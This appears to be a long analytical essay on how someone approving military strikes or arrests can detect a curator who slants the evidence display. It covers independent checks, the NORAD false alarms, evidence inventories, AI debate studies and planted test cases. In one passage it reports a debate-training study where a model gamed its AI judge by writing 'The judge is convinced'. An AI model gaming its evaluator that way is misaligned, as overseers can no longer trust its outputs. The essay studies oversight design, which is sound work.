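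If the curator keeps his old rule, the check supports 24 of the 30 rightful flagged cases and wrongly supports 6 of the 30 bad ones. It disputes the other 30. A supported case is therefore rightful 80% of the time, and a disputed case 20% of the time. The approver consents to the supported cases and refuses the rest, so wrongful approvals fall from 30 to 6 and rightful ones fall from 30 to 24.

Pressure on the people who run the check would reduce this gain. If the commander's budget cuts led the unit to miss half of the bad cases instead of a fifth, wrongful approvals would rise from 6 to 15, and the display would look the same.

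A curator who knows about the check can also do better than his old rule. To see how, express the probability that a case is rightful as odds. A supportive result multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and an unfavourable one divides them by 4. The approver consents when the odds are at least even, so her decision depends on the probability the display alone would give her:

- below 0.2, she refuses whatever the check finds;
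- from 0.2 up to 0.8, she follows the check;
- at 0.8 or above, she consents whatever the check finds.

The curator does best by putting every case at exactly 0.2 or 0.8. Let $w$ be the share he puts at 0.8. The average must still equal the 30% of cases that are rightful, so

$$0.8w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.3, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

About 17 cases go into the strong group, 13 rightful and 3 wrongful, and she approves them all. The other 83 go into the weak group, about 17 rightful and 67 wrongful. The check supports 80% of the rightful cases in this group and 20% of the wrongful ones, about 13 of each, and she approves those too. Before rounding, she approves 43.3 cases in total, of which 16.7 are wrongful.

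No other display rule gets him more approvals. The approval rate for a case at probability $\mu$ is zero below 0.2, $0.2+0.6\mu$ from 0.2 up to 0.8, and 1 at 0.8 or above. The straight line through the rates at 0.2 (32%) and 0.8 (100%) is never below the actual rate. The probabilities produced by any display rule must average 0.3, so its overall approval rate can't exceed the line's height at 0.3, which is 43.3%.

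| Arrangement | Approvals | Rightful | Wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display, no check | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Old display with check | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Check alone, curator shows nothing | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| Adapted display with check | 43.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The check helps less against this curator because he has designed his display around it. He makes the strong files convincing enough that the approver accepts them even when the check is unfavourable. He makes the weak files just convincing enough that she approves them when the check supports them, and it wrongly supports 13 of the 67 bad cases in that group. If a wrongful approval does as much harm as a rightful one does good, her net benefit equals ten rightful approvals, the same as with the check alone. So the check is still worth having, but the curator's display again does not improve her results.

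She can recover most of the loss by deciding in advance not to approve any file that fails her threshold on its own, even if the check supports it. The curator then gains nothing from the weak group. His best reply is to flag the 30 rightful cases and only 7.5 bad ones, so that the rightful share of flagged cases is 0.8. She loses nothing by following the rule, because the weak cases she would otherwise have approved were exactly as likely to be bad as good. But she has to judge the file before she sees the check's result, and she has to know how the curator chooses which cases to flag.

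### Can the curator learn about a hidden check?

Keeping a check secret may not protect it, because the approver's answers can reveal how accurate it is. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a sender who never sees the receiver's private source and observes only whether she says yes or no. He varies what he shows her and notes where her answers change. In the 100 cases, a curator who knows which flagged cases are rightful can measure the accuracy of the approver's hidden source by counting her refusals. If she refuses 6 of the 30 rightful cases and 24 of the 30 bad ones, the source is right 80% of the time.

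Vurankaya and Topcu prove that a sender can learn enough in this way to approach the payoff he would get if he knew the receiver's source from the start. His total loss over $T$ cases grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the limit on his average loss per case halves each time the number of cases rises sixteenfold. That is slow, but a targeting system may handle thousands of cases. Their sender also knows the receiver's preferences and learns the truth about every case, which a real curator may not. The hidden source never changes in their model, whereas a real approver could replace her check from time to time, which would make some of what the curator had learned useless.

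### A check that reads the curator's data

Suppose the second opinion comes from a program that receives only the curator's flag and summary. It supports every flagged case and disputes the rest. Under the old display rule, it is right about the 30 rightful cases and the 40 bad cases without a flag, so an audit would find it 70% accurate. But it supports all 60 flagged cases, half of which are bad, so the approver makes the same decisions as before and consents to 30 wrongful arrests.

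In general, if the check's result $r$ depends only on the display $d$, then

$$P(\text{rightful}\mid d,r)=P(\text{rightful}\mid d).$$

The approver would be worse off if she treated the program as independent, because she would combine a 50% flag with a supposedly separate 70% check and conclude that each flagged case was 70% likely to be rightful. People in Holbrook's drone experiment made a similar mistake when they became more confident after a robot randomly agreed with them.

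A program with the curator's raw data would be more useful, because it could use the detailed phone scores behind the "pattern match" flag to separate the strong matches from the weak ones that the curator had mixed together. But any error in the scores would still affect its results, and the curator could defeat it by choosing which scores to hand over.

### How much shared errors matter

Most real channels share some faults but not others. Engineers call an event that disables several channels at once a *common-cause failure*. For example, two working pressure sensors can both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because dirt has plugged the pipe connection they share.

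The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that it splits each channel's failures into an independent part and a shared part. The shared fraction is $\beta$. Fleming's model concerns the rate at which equipment fails, but the same arithmetic gives a rough answer for wrong reports. If two channels each err with probability $p$, the chance that both err on the same case is about

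$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2.$$

Suppose each channel errs 5% of the time and a fifth of those errors are shared. Both channels would err on the same target about 1.2% of the time, with $0.2\times0.05=0.01$ from shared errors and $(0.8\times0.05)^2=0.0016$ from independent ones. Someone who assumed full independence would expect 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran war, they would expect about 33 double failures when there would be about 150.

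A third channel with the same shared fault barely helps, reducing the total from 1.16% to 1.01%. Halving the shared fraction would bring the total for two channels down to 0.7%. An agency that wants fewer joint failures should therefore look for what its channels have in common before it buys another one. Rausand and Lundteigen list software, staff, procedures, maintenance crews and physical location among the common features.

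For physical sensors, a checklist in one widely used safety standard gives values of $\beta$ between 1% and 10%, and an older checklist gives values up to 30% for the worst designs. These figures describe accidents, so they are a poor guide to what a hostile curator could do. A curator who can influence both channels can make them fail together only in the few cases he cares about, and the average $\beta$ would still look small.

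### Second opinions from other AI models

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so if an army has one company's model review the work of another's, the processing is less separate than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed in error slightly more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so this kind of independence may become harder to get as models improve.

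Language models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. A lone dissenting model may be more useful to an approver as a reason to look again than as one vote among 15.

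These results come from exam questions and measure how often models agree when both are wrong, which is different from $\beta$. An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is closer to an approver's situation because the models reviewed work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so its advantage may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than an independent one. The study is also small, has a single author, and used reviewers that had no reason to hide errors.

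Even a model with entirely different weaknesses can assess only the evidence it is given. At Minab, a second model given the same outdated target entry would probably have classified the school as a naval facility, as the first did.

### Satellites, radars and a false attack

US missile warning has long been designed to use more than one kind of evidence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile itself. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". Sunlight or another heat source can fool an infrared sensor, but it is unlikely to produce a matching radar track.

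The system that Hart and Goldwater describe also processed and presented some of the data separately. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, analysed the data in Colorado and sent its results to three other command posts. For missiles launched from submarines, the satellites and the main coastal radars also fed all four posts directly. An officer at the Pentagon or at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, could therefore compare NORAD's results with a display of data that NORAD had not processed. For other missiles, the radar data went only to NORAD.

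On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass missile attack got into NORAD's live warning computers. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and began the procedures for a real one. But the radars were working normally and had detected no such missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon used the direct feeds to spot the discrepancies within 60 seconds. A conference of the command posts judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

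The false attack appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that it therefore did not look like a local fault. An officer who telephoned another post to check its screen would have learned that it showed the same attack. NORAD's computers fed all the screens, so on this point several command posts amounted to one channel. The sensors could contradict the display because their direct feeds branched off before the point where the false scenario entered the system.

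The sensors' negative reading was convincing because they would almost certainly have detected a real attack of that size, and because the officers knew the sensors were working. Someone approving a strike rarely has a channel like that. If a drone's camera shows no children in a yard, there may still be children indoors, and a blank result from a failed camera is no evidence.

The incident still led ten fighters to take off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that the military then spent $16 million on a separate test centre. Engineers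 no longer had to test software on the computers that warned of real attacks, so tests and warnings had one less thing in common.

### Having a second channel and using it

In June 1980 a faulty circuit at NORAD began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. SAC's display showed two missiles, then more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD also had no way to see what its own equipment was sending. The numbers were erratic and differed between command posts, so officers soon recognised them as nonsense. The 1979 scenario was harder to dismiss because engineers had designed it to resemble a real attack. A curator trying to deceive someone would also make sure his display made sense.

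SAC had direct data from the sensors, but its crews still ran to their bombers and started the engines because the duty officer had orders to alert them at any indication of attack. Afterwards, SAC told him that under most conditions he should compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the crews. NORAD also installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to others.

The need for speed can make people accept weaker evidence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US military instruction that keeps the requirement for both infrared and radar evidence in warning of an attack on North America. For regional missiles, which arrive sooner, commanders accept more false reports to get faster ones. Hayes also points out that the North American and regional warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could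 affect both. A commander who used the regional system to confirm a warning from the North American one would have less independent evidence than the separate names suggest.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that a reorganisation had made SAC, which would carry out much of the response to an attack, responsible for managing, maintaining and operating the sensors. NORAD's commander kept operational control of the sensors and still interpreted their data, so the separation was only partly lost. The senators found no evidence that the reorganisation had contributed to the false alarms, but they recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. Everyone they asked agreed, though hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

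### When results return through the same system

An approver can learn whether her channels are reliable by comparing their findings with what happened later, but only if somebody other than the curator tells her what happened. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that reports on the effects of force may pass through the same data systems that informed the decision, so that commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. They offer no measurements to support this argument, but the 100 cases show how the problem could develop.

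Suppose the approver has no check and consents to all 60 flagged arrests. The system that recommended them then writes the report on the results, using the same phone scores to decide whether each prisoner was a courier. It confirms all 60, including the man who delivers bread. The approver had thought that 30% of nominations met the standard, but the report appears to prove that at least 60% do. That is above her threshold, so she has reason to approve all 100 cases in the next batch without waiting for a flag, and 70 of those arrests would be wrongful.

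The report may also mislead the system's developers. If they use it as training data, the bread man becomes a confirmed example of a courier, and the system gives the next person with a delivery round a higher score. Refused cases don't correct this error, because nobody arrests those people and no result comes back.

Even an accurate damage report would not have exposed the mistake at Minab. To find it, somebody had to check what the building was, using evidence that did not come from the outdated target entry.

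Contaminated results can discredit a good check. Suppose the approver now adds the independent check that is right 80% of the time, and after a year the agency audits it against its own records, which list all 60 flagged people as couriers. The check supported 30 of them and disputed 30, and 24 of those 30 disputes were correct. But the audit counts every dispute as an error, so the check appears to be right only half the time, and the agency has a plausible argument for abolishing it.

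## Channels that could expose a misleading display

A well-designed channel can still fail if the curator can withhold information from it, overwhelm it with material or judge its reports against his own records. This section describes seven designs. Each would reveal some manipulations and miss others, and someone could disable any of them. Researchers have tested opposing presenters fairly often, though seldom on decisions about force, and some of the other designs are supported mainly by reasoning.

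### Records the approver picks

An approver who is told that "sampled footage shows no children" could open the archive and watch some of it. She has to choose the footage herself, after the request arrives, because a curator who knows which records she will open can check beforehand that they reveal nothing damaging.

Suppose a drone took 200 images of a yard, and ten of them show children. A curator who wants approval will put five images of the empty yard in the file. If the approver instead draws five of the 200 at random, she has a 23% chance of seeing at least one with children, and a 66% chance if she draws 20. She can improve her odds by using what she knows, for example by asking for images from eight in the morning on a school day.

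Digital signatures make such records harder to fake. The camera, or the archive that receives the image, uses a secret key to compute a code from the image, its time and its location. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and editing a single pixel makes the check fail. The approver can then confirm where an image came from, when it was taken, and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

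A valid signature doesn't show that the file is complete. The images of all five empty yards would pass the check. It doesn't show that a record is true either, since a signed database entry that lists a school as a naval facility proves only that the database contained that entry. But signed dates would expose an old image that a curator presented as current. At Minab, an approver who asked for the newest image of the building might have noticed the fence between it and the base.

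Whoever runs the archive or holds the keys can disable this channel. A superior can also disable it by leaving the approver no time to open anything. Secrecy is a harder problem than cost, because raw intercepts and informant reports reveal how an agency collects them. A cleared officer on the approver's staff could read the record and describe it to her. That would protect the source, but she would still be relying on a summary, even if someone other than the curator wrote it.

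### A list of everything the agency holds

An approver can ask for a missing record only if she knows it exists. An inventory would list every item the curator's side holds on a case, with its type, date and holder, even when the content stays secret. The software should add each entry when the item arrives, before anyone knows whether it will help the request.

To make later deletions visible, the software gives every entry a fingerprint, computed from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

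$$f_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\, f_{i-1}).$$

$H$ is a hash function, a standard calculation whose output, called a fingerprint, changes unpredictably if anything in the input changes. If a curator deletes entry 12, the fingerprints from entry 13 onwards no longer match the record. The curator could recompute them all, so a different institution, such as a court, has to keep regular copies of the latest fingerprint. The curator would then need that institution's help to hide the deletion.

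An inventory of the existing records lets an approver tell whether a record is missing from the display because it was withheld or because it doesn't exist. In the example of the 100 raids, the magistrate would see "surveillance log, not attached" on exactly the ten files whose logs the detective hid. At Minab, an inventory covering both intelligence systems would have included the analyst's note from 2019.

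A curator can get around a log of the evidence by keeping a telephone call out of the system, giving a damaging item a dull label, or burying it among 4,000 others. If every surveillance operation creates an entry, a detective who fears what one would reveal may also choose not to order it.

Even a bare entry in an inventory can reveal that an informant exists. US courts have dealt with a similar problem since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). An agency that withholds documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act usually has to list them and justify withholding each one, though courts sometimes accept that the list itself would reveal too much. An inventory for strikes could use broad categories, such as "one human-source report", and let only a cleared inspector see more.

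Connecting old databases would probably cost far more than the fingerprints, and existing records can be poor. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used it, according to Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors civilian harm.

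An inventory should record which software prepared a file and keep a copy of the screen as the approver saw it. Rerunning the software later may not be enough. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members of Congress in September that small changes in input can substantially change statistical AI's output. Chapa also warned that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

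The fingerprints reveal tampering reliably, but an approver can still ignore the list. Receivers in the laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information, so an approver might well scroll past items marked "not attached". A rule requiring her to open, or have someone open, every unattached item of certain types would help more than the list alone.

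### Someone to argue the other side

The political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents organise disagreement among their advisers instead of suppressing it. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he asks the executive to make sure the range of options has advocates, even out the advocates' resources, and spot malfunctions in the process before they affect the choice.

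This differs from appointing a devil's advocate, who objects because it is his job. George cites an account of how officials "domesticated" such critics during the Vietnam War, and notes that President Johnson's former press secretary also thought them ineffective. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of later research, however, finds that devil's advocates are of some help against conformity, despite serious difficulties in putting the idea into practice.

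When a strike or arrest is proposed, an opposing presenter would argue for refusing it or choosing a milder option. Of the seven designs, this one is the most likely to expose a false choice between bombing a building and doing nothing. The presenter needs the same evidence as the curator, time to read it and direct access to the approver. In his notes, George lists access to the president among an adviser's resources. He also warns that fast-moving crises strain the system just when balanced debate matters most.

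In the example of the 100 nominated arrests, an opponent who wants refusals and has the same phone scores would remove the curator's advantage completely. The opponent would point out the 30 bad cases among the 60 that the curator flags, and the approver would refuse those and approve the other 30, which are all rightful. Changing the mix of good and bad cases wouldn't help the curator, because the opponent gains by separating any mixed group that the approver would approve. If the opponent has time to examine only half the flagged cases, 15 wrongful arrests remain.

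Competition doesn't always work this well. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that its effect on how much senders reveal is ambiguous in general. Competing senders are guaranteed to reveal at least as much as colluding ones if, roughly, each can add whatever the others leave out. An opponent who receives only the curator's file can't add what the file omits. In a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two senders with opposed interests revealed information publicly, one after the other, and together revealed more than a single sender did.

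### Debates between AI models

An AI model could do the opposing presenter's job cheaply. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model judges. Researchers proposed this method in 2018 for supervising systems more capable than their overseers. Experiments usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. The judge's position in consultancy resembles an approver's usual position.

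For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. In each session, a participant recorded an answer, questioned one or two GPT-4o models over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers collected 448 sessions with one model and 448 with two.

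Among participants who started with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue against it, only 49% still had it right at the end. Among those with mainstream views, the figure was 40%. People who heard a debate were less overconfident than those who heard a single adviser, although both groups were overconfident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the latest large test, a set of five experiments with 507 people on little-known technologies. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial scores. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and AI models also served as judges.

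| Experiment and judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

Two independent experiments found that debate helped people and a lone adviser didn't. But 58% is not much better than a coin toss, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores in Carro's experiment could be due to chance. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but other models changed little or got worse. Replacing the human approver with a second AI is therefore a weaker safeguard than giving the human both sides of the argument to read.

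People did best when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones. These groups improved from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate produced no measurable improvement, so a detention board might do better to vote before its members talk.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked less once the critic had given its opinion, treating it as testimony when they should have verified it.

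A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. An approver with no time for a debate could therefore read one page of objections instead. Rebuttals may help more against a model that learns from its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models against an AI judge and found that an extra turn partly made up for a weaker judge. A model that argued alone learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced".

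None of these experiments had a curator removing evidence before the debate began. If a surveillance log has been removed from a file, two models that read only that file can debate it without ever mentioning the log. Elasky and colleagues note that, in earlier work, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. An approver is in much the same position as that judge if the critic can read everything on the inventory. The critic should also cite an item number for each objection, because AI critics sometimes invent problems. Anyone who restricts what the critic can read, or supplies both models, can make the critic's objections ineffective.

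### Cases with known answers

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices and then reveals that the weapon was fictitious. An inspector could test approvals of force similarly, but the result would depend on where the inspector inserts the fictitious case.

To test the display, a tester has to plant evidence before the file is assembled, because an obvious flaw in a finished file tests only the approver's attention. For example, he could invent a warehouse, put a surveillance log showing a family inside it into the archive, and see whether the log reaches the approver's screen. The same case can test the opposing presenter, which provides a partial check on someone who is meant to check the display.

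If a curator drops the contrary item in a share $q$ of cases, $k$ planted cases catch him at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

An inspector who plants 30 fictitious cases has a 96% chance of catching a curator who hides evidence in one case in ten, but only a 26% chance of catching one who hides it in one case in 100. To catch a curator who hides evidence only about a minister's rivals, the inspector would need to plant cases about people who look like rivals. A curator who can recognise the fictitious cases will pass every time.

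Planted cases are also dangerous, as the test scenario in NORAD's live computers showed. A fictitious target needs a block, outside the approver's control, that stops any order from reaching a weapon. Fictitious people in a police database could cause trouble for real people with similar names. An approver who knows about the tests may sign doubtful requests, assuming they are fictitious, so the inspector should count every such signature as a failure.

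Realistic cases take skilled people a long time to write, and the inspector has to work for somebody other than the curator. Software takes much less work to test, and the planted defects in the study by Smyth and colleagues could serve as a model.

### A second screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transfer that their screens displayed incorrectly. Someone who approves the use of force is vulnerable in the same way if she can see an order only through the curator's software.

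A separately controlled display would take the order directly from the system that sends it to the unit and show only the most important facts: the coordinates on a plain map, the weapon, the time, or the name and address of the person to be detained. The approver's own institution would maintain the software. The approver would sign what appears on this screen, and the unit's equipment would reject any order that differed from the signed one.

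A second display would reveal a swapped address or a larger bomb than the main screen showed. It would not reveal that the building is a school if its map takes its labels from the same outdated database, so that map should come from another source.

Direct feeds from the sensors exposed a false alarm at NORAD in 1979. During another in 1980, a duty officer with such feeds alerted the bomber crews because his orders didn't require him to compare them with the display first. The 1980 case suggests that an approver under pressure will probably ignore a second screen unless the procedure requires her to check it before she signs.

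A small, simple program costs less to write and inspect than a targeting platform, and the approver can read its five facts in under a minute. Secrecy is less of a problem than with original records, since she is already entitled to know what she is approving. But the network's administrators could disable the screen, or a commander could declare it unreliable and tell everyone to use the main one.

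### Consent before the software changes

In June 2017, ICE headquarters removed the release recommendation from its risk program on its own authority. Under a consent rule, such an edit would take effect only after the approver's institution had tested and accepted it. The institution's technicians would run the previous month's cases through the old and new versions, then read every case in which a score, recommendation or summary had changed. With the ICE edit, they would have seen that the new version never recommended release.

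The rule has to cover data sources, search settings and the underlying model as well as the screen's appearance. If it exempts "data updates", curators will start calling their edits data updates.

Requiring the approver's consent offers little protection when the approver works for the organization that selects the evidence. ICE, for example, would presumably have consented to its own edit. The requirement is better suited to a court that issues warrants through a police system, or a country whose officer approves strikes that an ally proposes. Even in these cases, the technicians have to be able to understand the new version without relying on the vendor's explanation.

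The main drawback is delay. Some security flaws can't wait for a committee, so the vendor could install an urgent fix at once, but the fix would expire after a week unless consent is given. A court would also need technical staff with security clearances, and few courts have many. There seem to be no trials of such a rule for software that recommends force.

### Evidence from outside

All the channels described so far depend on someone inside the state. Journalists, aid workers and relatives of the dead sometimes know what a strike did when the people who approved it don't.

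US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept (2019). An approver who read only the first announcement would have counted the strike as a success. A Pentagon investigation described by the Pulitzer Center (2023) acknowledged the civilian deaths but found that the military had followed standard procedure.

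Outside investigators can reach people whom the military doesn't. Amnesty International adviser Brian Castner told The Intercept in March 2019 that the group had interviewed 150 people about strikes in Somalia, and that none had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about them. The command also had more information than it published. In the first half of 2019, the command tracked seven reports alleging harm to at least 18 civilians, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020), but it acknowledged none for that year.

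In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept used outside records to examine the effect of AI on such strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival of Maven's image recognition in Somalia to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row below is the second divided by the first.

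| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could be chance, because there were so few strikes before Maven.

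The study doesn't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before its arrival, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that more junior commanders could now approve strikes, and that the military used contractors more. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. For the same reason, the lack of evidence that AI reduced harm is only weak evidence that it failed to do so. Maven could have made some strikes safer while the new rules made the rest more dangerous.

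The counts are minimums and depend on local reports, which can be wrong. *US Forces in Somalia*, by Airwars, says that it has become harder to tell who carried out a strike as countries such as Turkey have become involved. Airwars now has a category for unidentified international forces.

Officials can weaken outside checks by withholding information. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December. Officials can also reject what outsiders find. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were labourers on their way home. The military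 rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

Persistent outside investigators sometimes get a military to acknowledge civilian deaths. Airwars documented the 2025 bombing of Yemen strike by strike, and in a later report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks had killed more than 140 civilians, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026).

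Findings about a strike usually arrive months later, too late to protect the people it hit. They can protect others only if they reach approvers and lead to changes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no US rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Approvers could also consult outside sources before a strike. A recent commercial satellite image or a call to an aid group might reveal a school, though the call could warn the target.

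### Building human judgment in before the final approval

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that too much attention goes to the final approval. They say that by the time an AI system asks for it, the system has already shaped the choice by ranking targets and positioning forces. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the system's speed, so they would translate a commander's intent into limits and priorities that the software applies continuously.

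The essay models the system's behaviour as a mixture of frequencies. Slow components represent lasting matters such as the mission and the rules, and fast ones represent reactions to local events. People set a weighting function $W(f)$ in advance, which strengthens or weakens each part of the system's activity $A(f)$ to produce its behaviour. The essay gives no worked example or test results, and it doesn't explain how an officer would express an instruction such as "spare the school" as a frequency.

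Part of the argument holds even without the mathematics. A curator who shapes the display for one strike can't influence a limit that a commander set months earlier. In the Minab case, a rule that no strike may rely on imagery more than 30 days old would have required someone to look at a newer image. People who are involved early can also ask for a milder option before the staff has put work into a plan.

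Somebody has to translate the commander's intent into settings, and that person becomes a curator. The commander approves the settings from a display of what they are likely to do, so if it misleads her once, the error will affect thousands of cases. General rules also can't contain facts about individual buildings, so a rule like "Never strike within 200 metres of a school" protects only the schools in the database.

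A longer version of the proposal from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, where both work, includes a table of what people should do at each level of autonomy. When software only gathers data and makes recommendations, people must check its output and still make the decision. This version therefore complements a final veto more than it replaces one.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it engages, instead of overriding individual decisions. This monitoring could expose an edit like ICE's, but it would miss a single doctored file about a politician.

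These proposals respond to a real shortage of time. In his foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), Jan Egeland warns that AI can generate possible targets faster than people can validate them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. An approver could read a sentence in that time but could not open a record. Speed is a much better reason to skip a check when a missile is already in the air than when there is time to plan. For planned strikes and detentions, most checks can run before the request reaches the approver, in the day or two that ICE and US target reviewers already have.

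### Which channel catches what

The entries in this table follow from how the designs work, not from trials. "Partly" means the channel would expose only some misleading displays or would work only in combination with another channel.

| Manipulation | Chosen records | Inventory | Opposing presenter | Planted cases | Second screen | Consent to changes | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
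| Leaving out a contrary record | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Altering a record after collection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Presenting old evidence as current | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Changing what a score means | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Describing one order and sending another | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
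| Hiding a milder option | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Staging a scene or inventing an informant | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Misreporting the result | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

No channel covers more than about half of the rows well. A lie at the source is the hardest manipulation to catch, because a staged scene produces genuine, signed and properly listed records.

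### A minimum set for one strike

Suppose an allied headquarters says that a militia stores rockets in a warehouse, and asks a national approval officer to accept a night attack on it 40 hours from now. Her ministry tests software changes and runs planted cases throughout the year, so she has to arrange only the checks that concern this target.

1. Her staff obtain the inventory and compare its latest fingerprint with the ministry's copy. It lists 212 items, nine of them attached to the request. One of the others is an analyst's note from six months ago.
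2. She asks the archive for the newest image of the building and one from a random weekday morning.
3. An intelligence officer whose career depends on her ministry, not on the headquarters, spends four hours writing one page against the strike, with item numbers. He opens the note and learns that a bakery has moved into the rear of the warehouse, where people work at night.
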